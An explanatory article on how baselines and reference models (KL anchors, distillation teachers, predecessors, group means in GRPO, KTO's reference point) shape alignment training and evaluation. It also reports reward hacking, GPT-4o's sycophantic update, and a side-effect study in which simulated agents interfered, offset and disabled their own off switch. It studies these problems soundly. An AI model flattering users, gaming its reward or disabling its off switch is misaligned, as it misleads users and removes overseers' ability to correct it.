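# Reference Points in Alignment Training: How the Choice of Baseline Decides What Counts as Success

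## What a reference point is and where alignment training uses one

Alignment training is the part of a language model's development that shapes its behaviour, such as whether it follows instructions, admits what it does not know, refuses dangerous requests and tells users the truth when they would prefer flattery. Written specifications of good behaviour exist, but none is detailed enough to score every answer a model might give, so developers mostly work by comparison. They compare a newly trained model with the model they started from, a model trained for one subject, a qualified person or the version already in use. A reference point is whatever they compare the model's behaviour with, in training or evaluation, to decide whether it is good enough.

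Some of these comparisons are used in the training calculation and change what the model learns, while others change only how people describe the finished model. The two are easy to confuse because the same reference can appear in both places, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference by giving two models the same unfinished sentence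 about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, a deadline under a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Fine-tuning on example answers comes next. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that prompt tokens do not count, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mainly written by other models.

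In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second language model that gives any response a single number. It learns from many pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people have picked the better one. The InstructGPT team used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Mathematics and programming tasks often don't need a reward model, because a short program can check the final answer or run the tests. Training with these automatic checks began small (Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts) and has grown quickly. According to Lambert, a single experimental run in research on scaling it can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of processor time.

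OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same sequence for GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time: a pretrained base model, fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. Many developers have since added a step in which they train a specialist model for each domain and use these specialists to teach a single general model. Lambert traces the current form of this step to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and counts nine specialists used to train Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. He also notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about using it.

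### Policies and the distance between them

Mathematically, a model is a policy, written π, that assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. Each stage of training changes the policy it begins from, called the starting model, which may be a base model or one already fine-tuned on example answers. The reference model, π_ref, is the policy from which a training objective measures distance. It is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, though developers can also use a checkpoint from earlier in reinforcement learning.

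The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*y*) · ln( P(*y*) / Q(*y*) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model faces a question it cannot answer and has two options, to guess or to admit ignorance. The reference model guesses 99% of the time. Training produces a policy that guesses half the time and admits ignorance half the time. The divergence of the policy from the reference is

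0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 nats.

If we swap the two models, so that the reference splits evenly and the policy guesses 99% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.64 nats. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With the policy first, as in most alignment training, making a rare behaviour common raises the divergence much more than nearly eliminating a common one. If the policy could produce a response that the reference gives a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite.

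Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so there are too many possible responses to sum over. Developers instead estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy, computing the log probability of each one under both models, and averaging the differences.

### Anchor, target, yardstick and gate

A reference can do four different jobs, and a good deal of confusion in discussions of alignment comes from running them together.

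An anchor is a penalty for moving away. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and a policy can learn to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is known as reward hacking. Lambert lists some symptoms of excessive optimization, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

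reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β is the anchor strength, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The best policy under this objective is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high reward. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty.

A target is something for the model to imitate, such as example answers or a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response, the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a general language model, describes a version with seven specialist teachers, in which each training example goes to the teacher for its domain. The developers left out both the scores from the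 task environment and the penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the teachers' token probabilities were the only training signal in that stage.

Anchors and targets can use the same formula. If a teacher replaces π_ref, the penalty becomes a distillation objective. Training with an anchor also includes a reward that pulls the policy away from the reference, and developers expect the policy to end up somewhere else, whereas training with a target aims only to match the reference.

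The order of the two distributions matters for targets too. Fine-tuning on examples puts the target first, while on-policy distillation puts the student first. If the target splits evenly between two behaviours and the student shows one of them 99% of the time, the penalty is 1.61 nats under fine-tuning on examples but only 0.64 under on-policy distillation. Distillation therefore penalizes a student less for picking up one of its teacher's habits and neglecting the other.

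A yardstick is a comparison made in evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, reports an automated audit in which the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Neither comparison altered the model. Yardsticks still affect training indirectly, because teams commonly train several candidates with different settings and keep the one that scores best. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose a final version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did better on chat benchmarks, and would have released a different model if they had used another yardstick.

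A gate is a condition for release. It may be a fixed standard or depend on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison. It states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This reasoning is close to the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline.

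The same test can be used to track progress at one time and to decide whether to release a model at another. Until the spring of 2025, OpenAI let a poor result on its main safety evaluations block a release, but used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. That April, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, so that it tended to please users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had released the update after good results on its standard evaluations and in a small user trial, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update within days and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch.

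### Four references, and what to ask of each

The starting model is the usual anchor and a natural yardstick for how much a stage of training has added. It is seldom a target, because a policy that matched it exactly would have learned nothing.

Specialist models are mainly targets, and they can specialize in areas other than mathematics or code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The twelve teachers in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) include separate ones for safety, human preference and abstention. After training, the specialists often become the yardstick as well. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures a general model by what share of its six specialists' average gain it recovers. It also uses a frozen copy of the student as an anchor, so one training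 run can involve two references and three of the jobs.

Human experts write example answers for training, so they serve as targets. They make poor anchors because a KL penalty needs a probability for every token, and a person can supply answers but not probabilities. Experts are a more prominent reference point in evaluation and release decisions. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic judged that the model was well below its own researchers and engineers in automated AI research. The company also defines its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk by whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent, and it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not.

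Product launches commonly compare a new model with its predecessor, an earlier version of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new models as up to 30% faster than version 5.1 and clearer in their communication than past versions. Regulatory conditions can also refer to existing models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" from a duty to publish summaries of its safety documents. A model does not have to meet this condition to be released. During training, an earlier checkpoint sometimes serves as a teacher or as the reference model.

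Three questions apply to all four references. The first is what level of behaviour counts as achievable under each one. For an anchor, this depends on which responses the reference model already gives some probability. For a target, the teacher's level is not a strict limit, since the general model in *Branch and Consolidate* overtook one of its six specialist teachers.

The choice of reference also affects which flaws carry forward. In the two-option example, the reference model had a habit of guessing, and the policy incurred a penalty of 1.61 nats for cutting that habit by about half. The penalty formula doesn't distinguish bad habits from useful skills, so that distinction has to come from the reward. When the reference is used as a yardstick, a flaw can carry forward because the comparison doesn't reveal it. If the old and new models are equally prone to flattery, comparing them will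 show no change, and readers may take that as good news.

What a study shows about the choice of reference depends as much on its design as on its result. The most informative studies change the reference and hold the data, the reward and the amount of training constant. Many technical reports do not do this, because they are written to describe a working model, but they can still measure something narrower precisely. For example, the student in *Branch and Consolidate* recovered 97.0% of its specialists' average gain, against 79.8% for the strongest earlier method. This figure measures how well the student caught up with its teachers, and it would be just as high if the teachers shared a fault that the benchmarks did not test.

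## When a change of reference changes the verdict

A reference point can appear in a calculation without affecting the result, depending on how the calculation uses the comparison. The table gives invented scores for two candidate models, A and B, and for three references that a developer might use to judge them.

| | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80 | 50 |
| Candidate B | 70 | 58 |
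| Specialist models | 100 | 60 |
| Predecessor | 60 | 55 |
| Human experts | 75 | 45 |

A averages 65 and B averages 64, so A wins by a point. Against the specialists, A falls short by 20 points on honesty and 10 on helpfulness, an average of 15. B falls short by 30 and 2, an average of 16. A still wins by a point, as it would against any other reference, because subtracting the same numbers from both candidates doesn't change the difference between them.

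### Subtracting a baseline during training

Reinforcement learning has a similar property. It repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which researchers call the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest method, estimates that direction from sampled responses. For each response *y*, it multiplies the reward by ∇ ln π(*y* | *x*), the change in the parameters that makes *y* more probable. Suppose developers first subtract a number *b*, the baseline, from every reward. Its contribution to the expected update is

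E[ *b* · ∇ ln π(*y* | *x*) ] = *b* · Σ π(*y* | *x*) · ∇π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)

= *b* · ∇ Σ π(*y* | *x*) = *b* · ∇1 = 0.

The second line holds because the probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are. The baseline can differ from prompt to prompt, but the proof fails if the baseline depends on the response the model sampled.

Developers still subtract a baseline because it makes individual updates less noisy. Suppose a model with one parameter chooses between two responses with equal probability, and the first earns a reward of 11 and the second 10. The gradient term is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, sampling the first response moves the parameter by 5.5 and sampling the second moves it by −5. The average update is 0.25, but each single update is far from that average. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples move the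 parameter by 0.25.

### Five ways a reference can matter

Changing the reference can change which candidate wins when it shifts their scores by different amounts. A distance penalty can do this because it subtracts more from candidates farther from the reference model. Suppose A scores one point higher than B, but A lies 3 nats from the reference model and B lies 1 nat from it. A penalty of half a point per nat ties them, and a larger penalty puts B ahead. A different reference model could reverse the two distances, which would keep A ahead.

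A pass mark turns each difference into a pass or a fail. If the rule is that a new model must not regress from its predecessor, B passes and A fails, because A scores 50 on helpfulness and the predecessor scored 55. A's 20-point gain in honesty doesn't offset that loss. If the rule is to match human experts on both measures, A passes and B fails, because B scores 70 on honesty and the experts score 75. Win rates work similarly, since each response has to beat the opponent's.

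Dividing scores by a reference changes their weights. A reaches 80% of the specialist score on honesty and 83.3% on helpfulness, for an average of 81.7%. B wins with 70% and 96.7%, for an average of 83.3%. The specialists score 100 on honesty and 60 on helpfulness, so a point of helpfulness is worth 1.67 points of honesty, and B's 8-point lead on helpfulness outweighs its 10-point deficit on honesty. This is a little perverse, because a subject counts for more when its specialist is weaker. A would have won if the helpfulness specialist had scored above 80.

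A worst-case rule judges each candidate by its largest shortfall. Here that is 20 points for A and 30 for B, both on honesty, so A wins. If the honesty specialist had scored only 75, A's largest shortfall would be 10 points, on helpfulness, and B's would be 5, so B would win. The reference determines which measure counts as a candidate's worst. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants of DPO that use this kind of rule. DPO learns from pairs of responses by comparing how much the policy has raised each one's probability relative to the reference model. One variant, MinMax-DPO, minimizes the largest regret across groups of people, where a group's regret is its shortfall from the best it could have had. Another minimizes the loss of the worst-off group.

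In the last case, the value curve flattens, so a point gained near the reference counts for more than a point gained far above it. Suppose the value of each score is 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference)/10)). With the predecessor as the reference, A's values are 0.88 and 0.38 and B's are 0.73 and 0.57. B has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.63, because most of A's advantage in honesty lies on the flat part of the curve. With human experts as the reference, A's values are both 0.62 and B's are 0.38 and 0.79, so A has the higher average, 0.62 to 0.58.

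A developer could therefore announce either candidate as the better model without misreporting any score. Publishing the raw scores lets readers redo the comparison with another reference.

### GRPO and the group average

Some training methods have a reference of this sort built in. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has become one of the main ways to train models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of responses to each question, 64 in the original work, and each response receives a reward. Its advantage, the number that multiplies its update, is

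advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In GRPO, the group mean replaces a second network that earlier methods trained to predict the expected reward. GRPO also had a separate KL anchor, with a strength of 0.04 in the original experiments.

Lambert points out that a response's advantage depends only on its value relative to the other responses to the same prompt. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same advantages as rewards of 91, 92 and 93. If every response in a group flatters the user, the least flattering one may receive a positive advantage, and training will then make it more probable even though it still flatters the user.

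The group mean includes the response being judged, so it violates the condition in the proof above, but this does little harm. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for a group of size G, subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the *other* responses. With eight responses the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

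A subtler problem comes from unanimous groups. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the groups that remain. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight contain a correct answer, and the average success rate in those groups is about 15%. The baseline is too high for hard questions and, by the same reasoning, too low for easy ones. Correct answers to hard questions therefore get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues correct for this with weights based on the model's recent record, and report better results on five mathematical benchmarks. Their theorem concerns the credit that individual responses receive. When the method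 only subtracts the mean, discarding unanimous groups doesn't change the direction of the average update on a question, because those groups would have contributed nothing, but it does change how much each question counts relative to the others.

### What dividing by the spread changes

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* of G answers are right, the standard deviation is √(*k*(G − *k*)) / G. In an evenly split group of eight, it is 0.5, and dividing by it raises a correct answer's advantage from 0.5 to 1. If only one answer is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and that answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the difference for a single correct answer as nearly 3 times in groups of eight and up to 10 times in groups of 64 to 128.

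*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right gain weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, overstates the effect by describing evenly contested questions as contributing almost nothing. Bay and Yearick prove that the whole update from a group equals the contrast between its right and wrong answers multiplied by the standard deviation, or by the standard deviation squared if the division is left out. For the same contrast, an evenly split group of eight still produces a larger update than a group of eight with one correct answer, but the division reduces the ratio from 2.3 to 1.5.

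The division also changes what the training maximizes. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Without division, training raises the average of *p* over all questions. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO instead raises something close to the average of arcsin √*p*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short derivation for the limit of very large groups. The divisor approaches √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the expected update becomes

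∇*p* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √*p* ),

which small groups can only estimate. Under this objective, a percentage point gained at a success rate of 5% or 95% counts 2.3 times as much as one gained at 50%. That can reverse a ranking. A model with success rates of 2% and 60% on two questions has a higher average than one with 10% and 50%, but a lower average of 2 arcsin √*p* (1.03 against 1.11).

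Davis and Recht are unsure whether the transformation is worthwhile. It makes no difference when there is only one question, and a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum, answering everything correctly, under any increasing function of *p*. The choice of function matters when the model lacks the capacity to answer every question correctly, or when training stops early, as it does in practice.

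To estimate the size of the effect, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with one Llama model's success rate over 64 attempts at each. In the large-group limit, division raises the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems (success rates above 90% or below 10%) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because in many groups on such problems every attempt gets the same result. The hardest quarter of the simulated problems reached a 99% success rate with division and 88% without it. Each simulated problem had its own single adjustable parameter, so the simulation omits everything that questions share inside a real language model. Division also at least doubles the size of every update, so part of the gap may reflect faster learning.

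Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with a variant called Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Dr. GRPO produced much shorter incorrect answers. But Dr. GRPO removes two divisors, the standard deviation and the response length. Removing the length divisor is the more likely cause of the shorter answers, because dividing by length had reduced the penalty per token on long wrong answers. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

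### KTO and prospect theory

The flattening curve also has a counterpart in training. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles, holds that people judge an outcome *z* as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point *z*₀. In its standard form, the value of the outcome is

(*z* − *z*₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 · (*z*₀ − *z*)^0.88 for losses.

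A loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain, and each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this idea to language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only single responses with the label "desirable" or "undesirable", where DPO needs pairs. The outcome *r* is the amount by which training has raised a response's log probability, ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)). The reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average of *r* over the policy's own responses. With σ for the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, the value that training tries to raise is

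σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)) for desirable responses, and σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*)) for undesirable ones.

*z*₀ is meant to keep a model from being rewarded for crude changes. If a change makes a desirable response more probable but also moves the model far from the reference model overall, *z*₀ rises along with *r* and the value hardly improves.

The reference point *z*₀ controls which examples the model learns most from. The training code treats it as a constant when computing gradients, but it doesn't drop out like a baseline because it is subtracted from *r* inside the curve. For a desirable response with *r* = 30 and β = 0.1, setting *z*₀ to 0 puts the response where the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.045. If *z*₀ is 20, the slope is 0.197, and the example's gradient is more than four times as large.

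Calculating *z*₀ exactly would require many fresh samples from the policy, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They also trained a version of the Zephyr model on the same data with the reference point *z*₀ removed. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on general knowledge and programming barely changed.

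Replacing the curve with a straight line reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 6.1%. A straight line turns *z*₀ into a harmless constant, but it also removes the flattening that keeps extreme examples from dominating, so the drop can't be attributed to the reference point alone. The flattening also makes KTO largely ignore examples whose *r* is very far from *z*₀, which protects it from wrong labels but can make it skip examples that are merely hard to learn.

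The KTO paper proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the best policy under a KL penalty nor the predicted preferences between responses. If the reference point stays fixed, however, the addition does change the values that KTO's value function assigns to those responses. Pairwise preference data therefore cannot show whether people regard both responses as gains or both as losses.

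### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers working on simpler agents had already found that a badly chosen reference can reward unwanted behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to finish a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They subtracted a penalty from the task reward at every step:

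reward − β · *d*(current state, baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline. They then varied the baseline.

The obvious baseline for penalizing an agent's side effects is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. This works when only the agent changes things, but it can fail when something else does too. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it, and the starting state can no longer be reached. The agent can avoid the penalty for this by taking the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In language-model training, a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model is a counterpart to this baseline.

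The inaction baseline compares the world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will break when it reaches the end of the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase keeps incurring a penalty. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty, which the researchers call offsetting.

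The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action. Each action incurs a penalty once, when it earns its reward, and afterwards the rescued vase is part of the baseline. This removes the incentive to offset without bringing back the incentive to interfere. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase breaking after the agent places it on a moving belt, the method has to project the actual state and the baseline state forward with the agent inactive and compare the results.

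How *d* measures distance matters too. A simple version asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, and it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead takes the average, over all possible states *s*, of

max( R(baseline → *s*) − R(current → *s*), 0 ),

where R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The more options an action closes off, the higher the penalty.

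In the experiments, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline produced interference in the sushi restaurant, whereas an agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. With the inaction baseline, it produced offsetting whenever the penalty also covered reversible changes. Penalizing only irreversible losses avoided this, because the agent then incurred no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in all three of the main test environments. The researchers chose β separately for each penalty and environment, using a performance score hidden from the agent, so these results show each design at its best.

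No baseline was best throughout. In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. It never did so with the starting-state baseline, but with the inaction baseline it did under the versions of relative reachability that penalized only losses. The stepwise baseline also has a weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside. Because the baseline already includes this spill, the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee.

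## How a penalty for leaving the starting model limits what training can reach

A short formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty for any reward and any penalty strength β, and we can use it to work out how much of the reference model's behaviour that policy keeps.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(*y*) · *r*(*y*) − β · Σ π(*y*) · ln( π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ),

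where *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y* and the second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model. Now consider the policy

π_opt(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β · ln( π_opt(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ) + β · ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel:

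J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Only the last term depends on the policy, and its divergence is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the only optimal policy.

The formula is easier to use for two responses, *a* and *b*, because Z drops out:

ln( π_opt(*a*) / π_opt(*b*) ) = ln( π_ref(*a*) / π_ref(*b*) ) + ( *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ) / β.

The trained model's log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The reward gap must therefore be larger than β times the reference model's log-odds to overturn that model's preference.

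The model in the earlier example guesses 99% of the time when it cannot answer a question. The odds against admitting ignorance are 99 to 1, and the logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so admitting ignorance needs a reward advantage of 4.6β to become as likely as guessing. If the advantage is one point and β is 0.5, the optimal policy admits ignorance only 7% of the time, and further training won't raise that rate. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy admits ignorance 99.6% of the time.

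Kang (2026) shows in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if all rewards lie between −B and B, training with a penalty of strength β can change a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(2B/β) in either direction, and a response with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a response too rare to appear in sampling receives no reward in practice.

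Kang also distinguishes learning which response is best from learning the whole policy π_opt. He assumes the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the best response's reward exceeds the others' by a fixed margin. The number of comparisons needed to find the best response within an error of ε then grows only with ln(1/ε), whereas in earlier guarantees for recovering the whole policy it grows with 1/ε. In the guessing example, the reward model could rank admitting ignorance first long before training ends, while the best policy at β = 0.5 still guesses 93% of the time. A developer can use the ranking more directly by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, provided a good response is among them.

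### The reference model as a Bayesian prior

The formula for π_opt has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, e^(*r*(*y*)/β) as the evidence and π_opt as the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π_opt is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training approximates this distribution by changing the model's parameters. Filtering out unacceptable samples can also approximate a posterior of this kind, without changing the parameters.

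This reading explains why developers might want the penalty even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is undesirable even when that response really is the best one, because the model's responses lose variety and its probabilities no longer express uncertainty. They cite studies that observed this degeneration in translation, summarization and code generation.

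Unlike an ordinary Bayesian prior, which matters less as data accumulate, the reference model keeps its influence however many comparisons people provide. More comparisons make the estimated reward more accurate, but they don't systematically widen the reward gaps between responses. Reducing the reference model's influence takes a smaller penalty weight β, larger reward gaps or a new reference model partway through training. A pretrained model's probabilities also mostly reflect how common a response is in its training text, which can be a poor guide to how good the response is.

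### Exaggerating the reward

If the reference model pulls the policy away from what users want, a developer can compensate by overstating what users want. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a political prompt that has two possible responses. The reference model gives a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and the penalty weight β is 1.

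With these true values as rewards, the weights are 0.9 · e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 · e² = 0.74, so the best policy is left-leaning 77% of the time and neutral 23% of the time, for an average value to the user of 1.23. If the developer sets the rewards to 0 and 3 instead, the split becomes 31% to 69% and the average value rises to 1.69. The reference model favors the left-leaning option at odds of 9 to 1, a log-odds of 2.2, so the best policy is mostly neutral only when the reward gap exceeds 2.2, as it does when the developer raises it from 1 to 3.

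An infinite gap would produce the neutral response every time, but Wang and colleagues limit rewards to a range from 0 to B because very large rewards make reward hacking more likely. They prove that the best reward within this range gives B to every response whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average true value of the resulting policy's responses. The example fits this rule because 1.69 lies between the two true values.

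With only two responses, dividing β by three would have had exactly the same effect as the exaggeration. The method's advantage is that its threshold adapts to each prompt, whereas β is usually the same for all prompts. Wang and colleagues tested a relaxed version that steers a fixed model as it generates text. It won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with each baseline, averaged over their test settings, with GPT-4 as the judge. The proof assumes that the developer knows the user's true values. In practice, a learned reward model estimates them, and exaggeration enlarges its errors too.

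### When the trained policy misstates people's preferences

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer *a* to *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ is the logistic curve. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether the trained policy chooses between responses in the same proportions as people do. With β equal to 1, its probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

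p_ref(*a*) · p_reward(*a*) / [ p_ref(*a*) · p_reward(*a*) + p_ref(*b*) · p_reward(*b*) ],

where p_ref and p_reward are the reference model's and the reward model's probabilities for the same choice. The proportions match only if the reference model is indifferent between the two responses.

Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. The trained policy's odds of choosing apples are the odds among people multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model is indifferent, the trained policy also chooses apples 70% of the time. If the reference model chooses apples 10% of the time, the trained policy chooses them 21% of the time. If the reference model chooses apples 90% of the time, the trained policy chooses them 95% of the time. When people and the reference model favor the same option, the trained policy favors it more strongly than either does.

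A lopsided reference model can nearly erase a preference. If it chooses oranges 99% of the time, training on the 70% preference for apples produces a policy that chooses apples 2.3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the limiting case preference collapse. They show that replacing KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the problem. It also remains when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

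To see how lopsided real reference models are, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B. The reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the response gets longer. This makes the measurement hard to interpret. A model can assign one paragraph recommending tea a far lower probability than another recommending coffee and still recommend tea half the time, because each recommendation can be worded in many ways.

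Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −ln π(*y*), which makes the best policy proportional to e^(*r*(*y*)). On its own, this bonus gives too much probability to meaningless text, so the practical version applies it only to responses that the reference model finds reasonably probable and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. A drawback in some settings was longer responses. With β at 0.1, the version that matched preferences best on Llama-2-7B nearly doubled the average length, from 131 to 256.

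Matching proportions is a sensible goal for questions of taste but a bad one for questions with a right answer. If 70% of annotators chose the right answer, a model that matched them would be wrong 30% of the time.

### Why a prior can still be useful

Defenders of the penalty can reply that real rewards are unreliable. Korbak and colleagues note that annotators agreed with each other only 68% of the time in one well-known project and 72% in another. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, reproduce a formula that earlier researchers fitted to reward hacking:

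true reward = *d*₀ + *d*₁ · √KL − *d*₂ · KL.

True reward rises as the policy leaves the reference model, peaks where KL = (*d*₁ / 2*d*₂)², and then falls, even though the measured reward keeps rising. A well-chosen β stops the policy near the peak.

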